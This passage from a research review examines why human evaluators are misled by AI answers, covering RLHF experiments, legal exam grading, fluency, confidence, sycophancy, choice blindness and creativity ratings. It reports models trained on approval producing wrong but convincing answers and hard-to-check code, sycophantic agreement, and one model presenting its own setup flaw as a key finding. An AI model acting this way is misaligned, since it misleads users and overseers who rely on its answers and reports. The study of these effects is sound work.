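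The trained model's programs were harder to read than the untrained model's, with more tangled logic and fewer separate parts. In one pair of wrong programs, the untrained model's passed 58 percent of the official tests, but it was clear enough for the evaluator to spot a missing condition by reading it. The trained model's program passed only 33 percent. The evaluator couldn't follow it, so they wrote three tests instead and accepted the program when it passed them all.

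Evaluators also became more confident in some of their mistakes. On QuALITY they more often marked wrong answers as certainly right, while on APPS the increase was mainly in wrong programs they marked as 75 percent likely to be correct. These figures are a weak measure of calibration, because the payment scheme for APPS discouraged evaluators from saying they were unsure. The experiment also cannot separate the effects of an answer's length or confident tone from those of its argument.

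In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models only for correct answers. The models then gave more correct answers, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the other rewards. On APPS, evaluators also became better calibrated. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than the additional training itself, made the errors harder to see.

### Faults in the training

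Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll wanted to build on this experiment but found serious faults in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). When they repeated the QuALITY training, each model learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time. The original starting model already chose B in 88.5 percent of cases.

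They traced this to the length of the passages, which the code had cut to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, to save space. The critics used GPT-4o to compare the full and cut versions. By its assessment, the cut version lacked the information needed to settle about 86 to 88 percent of the questions.

The reward models scored each argument using only the question and the two possible answers, without the story, so they could not reward a true answer over a plausible one. If a model usually can't work out the right answer, training it on these scores can improve little except how convincing it sounds.

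Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then reran the training with the general reward. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason in writing before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. In the original experiment, it had fallen from about 52 to about 50 percent.

To separate the effect of the missing text from that of the newer model, the critics put the cuts back and kept their other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text explains most of the failure to learn. But in the original study accuracy fell while the reward rose, and that did not happen here. This result therefore doesn't support the critics' claim that the missing text fully explains the original pattern. The older model or the way it was prompted probably also contributed.

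Wen's team replied that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators can't check long texts either. This is partly fair, since their own evaluators had time to read only about a fifth of the passage. But the team doesn't mention the cuts in the paper, and presents the training as standard practice. A developer who wanted correct answers would have no reason to hide most of the story from the model that has to answer.

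The critics did not repeat the human study, so its measurements stand. People who were paid to be right, and who had the passage in front of them, accepted many more wrong answers after the model was trained with a reward that could not detect errors. This is good evidence that people can be misled in this way, which matters wherever evaluators lack the means to check answers, but it is not good evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. Better training would probably produce a much smaller increase than the 24 points found on QuALITY.

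The APPS result is more reliable. The experiment's code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. But most of the descriptions were intact, and the critics think the truncation probably doesn't explain most of the effect. Models rewarded only for fully correct programs also misled evaluators much less. If those models had the same length limits, the limits can't be the main cause.

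Nobody in this dispute denies that training on human approval rewards misleading answers. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll call this clearly true in theory and say it has already happened in deployed products trained on their users' reactions. But they doubt that the experiment shows how strong the effect is when paid annotators give the ratings.

### Expert grading of whole pieces of work

Most professional work has no single right answer, so a test of it needs experts who can grade a whole document. Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts, selects its members partly by exam. Candidates take a multiple-choice test on the law and then have two hours to write a judgment on an invented case. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) entered three models in that year's exam, each with a system for looking up statutes and earlier rulings.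 The official jury graded the models' answers, and GPT-4o separately graded the written judgments.

| Model | Jury: use of legal provisions (of 30) | Jury: language (of 10) | Jury: total (of 100) | GPT-4o: total (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 7 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 | 7 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 85 |

A pass required 50 points and no fundamental errors. GPT-4.1 had answered 74 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but its written judgment relied on irrelevant rulings and dealt with a legal problem that did not arise in the case. Claude reached a largely correct decision, but its reasoning was faulty and it cited provisions that don't exist, errors that someone who checked only the outcome would have missed.

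The jury praised the style of the two stronger models. GPT-4.1's text closely resembled a professional judgment, and Karp and colleagues report that at first even the jury thought the judgments were legally sound, but changed its mind after reading more closely. One examiner said that the text looks legitimate "until you read it carefully". The examiners worried that inexperienced lawyers would not notice the legal flaws.

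GPT-4o had the official grading criteria and the correct legal analysis, yet it gave every judgment 28 of the 30 points for legal provisions and put the weakest text only five points behind the best. The jury's marks are more credible because the examiners could name specific errors, such as a panel with the wrong number of members. But three texts about one case are a small sample. Exam secrecy also prevented blind grading, so the jury knew that models had written the judgments and may have graded them more harshly. The examiners said that knowing this made no difference because the texts were so unlike candidates' work.

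These models are well behind those of late 2026, so their marks are a poor guide to how a current model would do in the exam. Newer models have since narrowed the gap with professionals in other fields, though it remains wide. In the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators compare models' work on real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and data analyses, with what a paid professional delivered. When the index came out, the best model's work was at least as good as the professional's in 2.5 percent of projects. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 has raised this to 15.8 percent. Unlike these evaluators, a client who hires a model instead of a person would have no professional's version to compare its work with.

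In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI's staff graded models on the kind of work the staff do themselves, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They marked each piece of work against a list of the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100 percent means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In October 2026 the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65 percent. Hong and colleagues point out that the models may have met mainly the easier requirements, so they had not necessarily done 65 percent of the work. For example, the models produced promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece.

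A second round in November compared newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. None of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to grade, which may be why the index doesn't reflect a difference that people could see. But there were few tasks and Epoch set the standard itself, so graders at another organisation might have found a smaller gap or ranked the two models differently.

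In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their response length limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. Astra reported this as a key finding about what the models could do. Epoch's graders recognised it as a flaw in the set-up, but a reader who saw only the write-up could easily have believed the finding.

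## Experiments on fluency, confidence, length and flattery

Wen and colleagues' experiment could not separate the effects of length, tone and argument on evaluators' errors. Experiments that vary one feature at a time can isolate each effect, but it is hard to vary only one because changing a text's style often changes its content.

### Older research on fluency

Psychologists studied how fluency affects judgments of truth long before language models existed. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Reber and Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read. People judged the easily read statements true slightly more often. Repeating a statement also makes people more likely to believe it, probably because a familiar statement is easier to take in. *The Truth About the Truth* (2010), by Dechêne and colleagues,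 pooled the repetition experiments and found an effect of 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations.

Irrelevant detail can also make an explanation more appealing. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg and colleagues gave people good and circular explanations of psychological findings, some of which mentioned brain research that added nothing to the logic. Lay people and students, but not experts, found the explanations more satisfying with the brain research, especially the circular ones. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues replicated the main effect in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (2015), but found that pictures of brains did not increase it.

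Some people find meaning in text that has none. In *On the Reception and Detection of Pseudo-Profound Bullshit* (2015), Pennycook and colleagues used computer programs to string buzzwords into grammatical sentences, such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty". On average, people rated these sentences between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound.

Emptiness is harder to identify in ordinary prose. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked people to label models' answers for empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unsupported claims and statements that were true but misleading. Agreement beyond chance was only 0.03 to 0.18, depending on the label and the study. One person's judgement that an answer is empty is therefore weak evidence that it is.

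### Confidence and length

A language model assigns a probability to each answer it might give, and this probability is a fairly good guide to whether the answer is right, but users normally see only the words. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of this information people get from the words. Each of 301 people in the United States read a model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The questions were either multiple-choice exam questions, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, or trivia questions, answered by a version of GPT-4o.

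One measure of success is how often a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50 percent. The figure was 75 to 78 percent for the models' internal confidence, but 59 to 60 percent for people who read the models' ordinary explanations. On the exam questions, people also greatly overestimated how often the models were right. This was partly because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so GPT-3.5 got only 55 percent of its set right. People who know a model from everyday use could reasonably expect it to do better.

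In a further experiment, the researchers varied the model's stated confidence (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) and the length of its explanation (long, short or none). For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Each question appeared in all nine versions, spread across different participants, so the answers were equally accurate in every version.

People's confidence closely followed the wording. It also rose with length, although length was unrelated to correctness. With long explanations, they rated a right answer above a wrong one 54 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent when they saw only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was. The difference could be chance, but the extra text didn't help.

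Making the model sound unsure could also change the content of its answer, because it added reasons for doubt. One question was about two carts that collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they have the same velocity, but the long, unsure version added that they might be moving in different directions. A reader who lost confidence may have been reacting to this false objection as well as to the tone.

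One remedy is to match the model's wording to its internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the judgements where the two already matched. People's estimates in this subset were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the exam questions did not improve. Few of them knew the subjects, so they had little other way to find the answer when the wording signalled doubt. They chose the model's answer in 82 percent of cases. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of the same questions.

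In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the system expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less and answered more accurately, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. Expressed doubt is the best-supported remedy for misplaced confidence, but it depends on the model expressing doubt when its answers are likely to be wrong. If a model has high confidence in a wrong answer, wording that accurately reflects that confidence will make the error more persuasive.

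Assertive wording also makes mistakes harder to spot in longer texts. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They told the models to sound either cautious or authoritative, and hid these instructions from the crowdworkers who marked the texts for errors. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers themselves checked 300 texts for each type of error.

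The crowdworkers underreported factual errors overall, more so in assertive texts and less so in cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer, probably because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims. Hosking and colleagues did not hold correctness fixed, so the result depends on their own checking, which they acknowledge is not strictly unbiased. They did not test a remedy.

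Their data also suggest that people's overall impression of a text affects their answers to specific questions about it. When the researchers showed a text beside a request it had not been written for, crowdworkers rightly called it irrelevant, but also reported more factual errors in it. Evaluators who are asked to rate factual accuracy separately from quality may therefore still let one judgement affect the other. When other crowdworkers gave each text a single overall score, a factual error lowered the score much less than a refusal to answer did.

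### Density and references

References should help readers judge an answer, because readers can look them up, but they become another surface cue if readers only count them. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had three evaluators judge answers from four chatbots over three rounds, without knowing which chatbot wrote each one. The evaluators tended to give higher marks to dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were reliable or relevant. When asked about the rights of delayed bus passengers, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and Le Chat wrote 386, but Gemini's answer was not correspondingly better.

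The last round included questions about things that did not exist. Gemini described the outcomes of an invented summit on AI and democracy in Brussels, citing credible sources that covered the topic but not the event. When asked about an invented UNESCO charter on AI education, it correctly answered that no such charter existed, but then listed changes UNESCO had made in the field, which the researchers regarded as speculation. None of the three evaluators objected to this second answer, although all were academics who knew the study's purpose.

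This account of how references mislead is plausible, but it is weak evidence of how often they do. Oliveira and colleagues did not vary the number of references in otherwise identical answers, and the answers with the most references were often also the longest. The three evaluators belonged to the research team, and they disagreed widely. When they rated the relevance of an answer about a train journey, one gave the lowest possible score, another the middle score and the third the highest.

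### Agreement and flattery

Evaluators may also favour an answer because it agrees with them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested this on 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public training dataset of crowdworkers' choices between two replies. GPT-4 labelled the replies for 23 features, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people chose. But people also favoured truthful replies, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

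Sharma and colleagues then collected 266 common misconceptions and had crowdworkers choose between a reply that endorsed the misconception and one that corrected it and explained why. To make the false replies as convincing as possible, they generated 4,096 for each misconception and used a reward model to pick the best. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, usually preferred the correction, but they sometimes chose the false reply, and did so more often when the misconception was harder. The misconceptions were not the crowdworkers' own, so the experiment does not show whether people like to hear their own mistakes confirmed.

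The reward model used in training Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the false reply above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually scored the correction higher, though it still favoured the false reply for 45 percent of the hardest misconceptions.

A preference for agreement is harmless when the user is right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a model to judge both how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one. Chatbot Arena's votes come from users of its website, and Community Alignment's come from annotators in five countries.

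| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the apparent preference for agreement in HH-RLHF is therefore a preference for replies that agree with users who are right. In Chatbot Arena, by contrast, people favoured agreement most strongly on moral and personal questions where the user was wrong. Chatbot Arena users often vote on replies to their own questions, while the HH-RLHF crowdworkers only imagined that they had written the requests. That may explain the difference, but the datasets also differ in the questions asked and the models compared. These figures weaken the general claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter, but not the narrower claim that it does so when people judge advice about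 themselves.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied this situation in three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom readers of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. They read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. GPT-4o wrote the supportive replies, then rewrote them to reach the opposite verdict in the same style (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, a preprint with the same title). In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot instructed to either support or condemn what they had done.

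Participants rated the quality of the supportive replies higher, by 0.64 and 0.90 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined disputes and by 0.46 points in the live chats. They also trusted the supportive chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. After the live chats, those who had talked to the supportive chatbot rated themselves about a point more in the right. Participants called the supportive and critical chatbots objective about equally often.

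Two possible remedies did not work. A supportive verdict made people feel more in the right, and a machine-like tone did not reduce this effect. Telling people that an AI had written the reply lowered their opinion of its quality, but not its influence on them.

These experiments had no neutral condition, so the gap in ratings may be due as much to people disliking condemnation as to their liking support. In the live chats, the critical chatbot treated people's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever they had done. Nobody had established who was at fault in those conflicts, so some participants may have had good reason to rate its advice poorly.

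In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) told GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and also tested it with no special instructions for comparison. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version ended up right 82 percent of the time, the one with no special instructions 60 percent and the strongly sycophantic one 9 percent. Without such pressure, all four versions did about equally well on a test of general knowledge.

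In a separate experiment, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. They rated the objective assistant lower than the ordinary one on five-point scales, by about 0.8 points for respect, 0.6 for satisfaction and 0.5 for trust. The openly sycophantic versions were rated no higher than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users' stated views 72 to 80 percent of the time on standard tests. People seem to have penalised disagreement more than they rewarded extra flattery.

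Respect fell the most, so people may have been reacting to tone. The objective assistant had instructions to be respectful, but Naveed and Fain did not vary tone and agreement separately, and cannot tell whether people disliked its tone or how much it agreed with them. They also measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so they did not observe anyone preferring a wrong answer to a right one.

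Two other studies suggest that people care more about how such assistants make them feel than about the advice itself. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic one. These people were especially likely to say that their choice had understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that it had given the most useful advice. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports that people respond well to an assistant's excitement about what they say, but not to its obsequiousness. Blatant flattery may therefore be less of a problem for evaluation than warmth that readers don't recognise as flattery.

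### Swapped choices

All this research treats a person's choice between two answers as a real preference, but some of these preferences may be very weak. Researchers test this by studying choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's choice has been swapped for another option. In the original experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter sometimes handed them the other photograph before they explained their choice. They noticed only 13 percent of the swaps as they happened, and gave confident reasons for choices they had not made.

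Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated this with the kind of comparison used in RLHF. Fifty people recruited online each judged 20 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF. After some of their choices, participants were shown a new page with only one reply, described as the one they had selected, and were asked to justify it. For four of the 20 pairs, it was the reply they had rejected.

Participants failed to report 91 percent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people reported none. One participant compared two replies about why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that linked the name to the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other reply, which wrongly called Lucifer itself a planet, for its "specific and accurate information". Other participants gave reasons that fitted their original choice better than the reply on the screen, so some people remembered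 their reasons without noticing or mentioning the swap.

Fifty people are enough to establish an effect this large. Each person saw four swaps, so the estimate is less precise than one from 200 independent trials, but the finding that most swaps went unreported still holds. It is much weaker evidence about specialists, people with more at stake, or pairs in which one reply is clearly better. The participants agreed with the original HH-RLHF choices only 56 percent of the time, which suggests that many pairs were close in quality. Some participants may also have noticed swaps without reporting them. Forty percent showed some awareness of the swaps, in some cases only in a questionnaire at the end, and paid online workers may hesitate to tell a researcher that the website is wrong.

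The experiment shows that a person's explanation is poor evidence of why they chose an answer, so asking evaluators for reasons is a weak safeguard. It does not show that 91 percent of recorded preferences are worthless, because a normal annotation system records the choice before anyone can swap it.

Wu also studied what unreliable choices would do to a reward model, by randomly reversing some of the labels in HH-RLHF before training. With 10 percent reversed, the reward model's accuracy at predicting people's choices fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The reason is that random reversals shrink the differences between scores without changing their order. If people prefer A to B with probability p, and a share s of labels is reversed, A wins with probability

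p × (1 − s) + (1 − p) × s

When p is 80 percent and s is 10 percent, this comes to 74 percent. A still wins, but under the Bradley–Terry formula its lead over B shrinks by about a quarter. In the experiment, reversing 16 percent of labels halved the average lead for the smaller of two reward models, and reversing 33 percent halved it for the larger. With half the labels reversed, selecting the highest-scoring of many answers was no better than picking one at random, although the selected answer's score kept rising as the number of answers increased.

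A developer who checks only accuracy can therefore miss some of the damage. The damage is worst when the reversals affect close pairs, where people are also likely to be least sure. Collecting more labels averages out random errors, but not a shared preference for long or confident answers. That preference also won't lower the measured accuracy if the people who label the test set share it.

### When clear writing is a fair cue

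It can be reasonable to judge an answer partly by its style. A cue is informative if right answers have it more often than wrong ones. Suppose that 160 of 200 answers are right, and that 90 percent of the right answers but only 45 percent of the wrong ones are clearly written. Then 144 right and 18 wrong answers are clear, so 89 percent of the clear answers are right, compared with 80 percent of all answers. Such a difference is plausible when people write the answers, because writing clearly often takes some understanding of the subject.

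If a model is right 80 percent of the time and writes every answer clearly, clarity doesn't help readers tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A reader who learned from human authors to trust clear writing will not notice that this no longer works. Training on human approval can make the problem worse by improving the style of wrong answers in particular.

People can also overlook a cue that indicates accuracy. When Hosking and colleagues told models to use complex language, the researchers found fewer factual errors in the results, but crowdworkers' estimates of those errors hardly changed. Whether a cue is reliable therefore has to be measured for each model and task.

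Clarity is also useful without such correlations, because it can make mistakes easier to find. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, an evaluator read the original model's program and spotted a missing condition, but could not follow the trained model's tangled program and accepted it after three tests. A clearly written argument deserves more trust once someone has used its clarity to check it.

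## How people rate originality in stories, short ideas and peer review

Because originality so rarely has a ground truth, psychologists usually ask several people to rate it and then measure how far they agree.

### The consensual assessment technique

The standard method is the consensual assessment technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. Cseh and Jeffries (2019), in *A scattered CAT*, set out its rules. Researchers collect works, such as poems or collages, that people made for the same or a similar task. Judges who know the field then rate how creative each work is. They work alone, see the works in different random orders, and get no training or definition of creativity. If their ratings agree well enough, usually with a reliability of at least 0.7, each work's average rating becomes the measure of its creativity.

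The technique avoids the long dispute over what creativity is. Amabile calls a work creative "to the extent that appropriate observers independently agree it is creative". Agreement is therefore both the definition of creativity and the test for it. The technique does not include a search for earlier sources.

Judges also rate each work only against the others in the set, so the best of 200 dull poems gets a high rating. A high rating is therefore evidence only that a work stood out from its set, and average ratings from different studies can't be compared.

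The reliability figure describes the average of the whole panel, so it rises with the number of judges. If a single judge has reliability r, a panel of k judges has

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A large panel can reach 0.9 even though any two of its members barely agree.

### Expert and lay judges

Experts are expensive, so many researchers use students or online workers as raters instead. *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2008) tested whether this changes the results. The researchers asked 205 students to write a three-line science fiction poem in about ten minutes. Ten published poets and 106 other students then rated the poems from 1 to 6.

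The students' panel was more reliable than the poets' (0.94 against 0.83), but only because it was so large. For panels of ten, reliability was 0.80 for the poets and 0.58 for the students. By the formula above, a single poet's rating has a reliability of about 0.29 and a single student's about 0.12. The two groups' average ratings correlated at only about 0.2, so the students shared some basis for their ratings, but it was mostly different from the poets'.

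The students also appeared far more generous, with an average rating of 4.5 against the poets' 3.1. That difference is less trustworthy because one poem's average from the students is given as 6.88, above the scale's maximum of 6.

The gap is smaller for more familiar material. Kaufman, Baer and Cole (2009) compared the two kinds of judge on short stories in a second study, *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique*, and found a correlation of 0.71. Most students have read far more fiction than poetry, which may explain the difference. Kaufman and Baer (2012), in *Beyond New and Appropriate*, suggest using judges with intermediate knowledge as a possible compromise. But Cseh and Jeffries describe experiments in which such judges could replace experts for a writing task but not for an engineering design task. Lay ratings of originality are probably least useful for technical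 work.

Judgements of creativity also change as people think about them. In *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity* (Sathya, Huang and Cheng, 2026), 115 readers judged model-written stories immediately and again after reflection. Reflection substantially changed their ratings and how much they agreed with each other.

### Poems and prose by language models

The best-known study of model-written literature, *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), used lay readers. Porter and Machery had ChatGPT 3.5 imitate ten poets, including Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson and Plath, and kept the first five poems it wrote for each. Readers who saw these mixed with five real poems by the same poet did slightly worse than chance at telling which were which. In a second experiment, readers scored ten poems on 14 qualities, including originality,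 and tended to score ChatGPT's higher.

Porter and Machery think readers preferred ChatGPT's poems partly because they were easier to understand. Readers more often complained that the human poems didn't make sense. About 90 percent of the participants read poetry a few times a year at most. People are more likely to judge a statement true when it is easy to read, and ease of reading seems to have a similar effect here on judgements of literary quality.

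Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, went through all fifty of ChatGPT's poems. One imitation of Chaucer reproduced lines from the opening of the *Canterbury Tales*, and an imitation of Dickinson began with the whole first stanza of her "Hope is the thing with feathers". A reader who doesn't know these lines can't tell that they are copied.

Davis also objects to the word "indistinguishable". Nearly all of the imitations were in regular metre, and most had four-line stanzas with one of the same two rhyme schemes. A simple rule based on form correctly identified about 88 percent of both ChatGPT's poems and the real ones. Davis wrote the rule after seeing the poems, which inflates its accuracy on them, but it wrongly flagged only about 15 percent of the 702 poems in a separate anthology. Readers could have used the poems' form to tell them apart, but did not know what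 to look for. Davis expects that a few labelled examples would have taught them, though he did not test this.

Expert writers judged models' prose much more harshly. In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) worked with eight creative writing specialists to draw up 14 yes-or-no tests of a story, some of them about originality. Ten other specialists applied the tests to 12 stories by professional authors and 36 by ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. The professionals' stories passed 85 percent of the tests on average, while the models' passed between 9 percent (ChatGPT) and 30 percent (Claude). The specialists' agreement beyond chance was 0.41 on individual tests. They agreed more on the total number of tests a story passed, with a correlation of 0.69.

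These models are now very old, and the professional stories set a high standard. *Measuring Psychological Depth in Language Models* (2024), which had non-experts among its judges, reports a more favourable result for models. But it also used more elaborate premises and prompts, so the choice of judges may not explain the difference.

A follow-up study, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), gave the same texts to both trained writers and general readers. 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote passages from the same instructions and samples. For 30 of the authors, the researchers also trained a separate version of GPT-4o on each author's complete works. The writers (who never judged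 their own passages) and 516 college-educated general readers then chose between a human and a model passage without knowing which was which.

The table shows how often each group chose the model's passage. The figures for the prompted models are calculated from the published odds ratios.

| Model and question | Expert writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted: closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
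| Prompted: better written | 27% | 57% |
| Trained on the author: closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |
| Trained on the author: better written | 58% | 70% |

General readers therefore liked prose that experts rejected. They also hardly agreed with one another on the quality of the prompted passages, with agreement beyond chance of 0.08, compared with 0.41 among the experts. Their average preference is clear because so many of them took part, but one general reader's choice does little to predict another's.

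After the extra training, experts preferred the model's passages too. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute this partly to the removal of habits typical of model writing, such as frequent clichés. If so, the experts had earlier disliked the passages partly because they recognised the style, which a developer can change without giving the model better ideas. The study did not measure originality, and its task was to imitate an existing author's style. Training made the passages more faithful to that style, and readers judged them better written, so a preference for a text is poor evidence that it is original.

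### What people count as original

A single rating of originality may combine several judgements. Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues, in *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?* (2025), separated three: uncommonness (few people would give the answer), remoteness (far from everyday ideas) and cleverness (insightful or witty). They analysed the ratings that 72 people with degrees in science, engineering or related fields gave to undergraduates' short answers to design problems, such as how to reduce traffic congestion. About half of the raters first saw three example answers with scores.

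People's originality ratings correlated moderately with all three qualities. Among people who saw examples, the ratings depended less on remoteness. They also appeared more closely linked to cleverness, but that change could have been due to chance. Laverghetta and colleagues suggest that people without examples have to search their memories for comparisons, which draws their attention to how unusual an answer is. If so, someone who remembers few comparable ideas will find more answers original.

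GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku did the same task. Without examples, GPT-4o-mini's originality scores were more closely related to uncommonness and remoteness than to cleverness. With examples, the models' scores for all three qualities became nearly interchangeable with their originality scores, with correlations of up to 0.99, while people at least partly distinguished between the qualities.

The models nonetheless matched the reference scores better than people did. Their correlations were 0.60 and 0.67 without examples and 0.74 and 0.76 with them, compared with 0.44 and 0.47 for people. But the reference scores came from at least three other raters with engineering training, so "accuracy" here means agreement with other people's opinions. Nobody checked whether an answer already existed. A model could match these scores closely and still repeat any mistakes the raters shared.

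### Similarity between works

Even an excellent judge of single works can miss a lack of originality that is visible only when many works are compared. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one opening idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people each rated six stories without knowing that some of the writers had been offered a model's ideas.

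Access to one idea from the model raised the average novelty rating by 5.4 percent, and access to five raised it by 8.1 percent. The writers who scored lowest on a separate word test of creativity gained the most. Doshi and Hauser then compared the texts using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. Stories by writers with access to the model's ideas were more similar to one another than stories by people working alone were. The increase in similarity was less than one point on a 100-point scale, or about a tenth of the range among the unaided stories.

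The ratings and the similarity scores are compatible because they measure different things. If a model uses the same twist in 30 percent of its stories, someone who reads one story can't discover this, however expert they are. Someone who reads two has a 9 percent chance of seeing the twist twice, and someone who reads ten has an 85 percent chance of seeing it at least twice. Amabile's technique would partly solve the problem if every judge read the whole set, as Kaufman's poets did, but that becomes impractical with hundreds of longer texts.

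The effect is much larger when the model does all the writing. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) passed stories through six stages of planning, writing, reviewing and revising, with either a different person or a fresh copy of GPT-4 Turbo at each stage. Lay raters gave the model's stories 5.10 out of 7 for creativity and the people's stories 4.35. Diversity, measured as one minus the average similarity to other stories from the same prompt, was 0.19 for the model and 0.53 for people. Two stories that the model produced separately were both about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter. Each rater saw only eight of the project's 427 stories, so few could have noticed the repetition.

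In another version of the experiment, a person wrote only the initial plan and the model did the rest. These stories were more varied than those the model planned and wrote itself, but received similar creativity ratings. The model's lack of variety therefore came partly from its choice of ideas, which readers don't see when they read a finished story.

*Designing human and generative AI collaboration* suggests how a single story can seem richer while a collection becomes less varied. As the model did more of the creative work, the average number of genres per story rose from 3.45 to 4.07, as classified by GPT-4o. But the stories drew more on popular genres such as fantasy and mystery, and less on personal experience.

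GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, but newer models have the same problem. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared stories by ten models with stories by people and found that the models' stories were consistently more alike, especially those by the most advanced models. Neither telling the models what to avoid nor adding randomness to their choice of words solved the problem.

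Some claims that models give similar answers are weaker because they lack a human comparison. An earlier study asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and found that the answers fell into two main clusters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that nobody measured how varied people's answers would be, and people may well use the same few images too. The objection doesn't apply to Li's or Thennal D K and Hatzel's results, which include human stories.

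### Peer review

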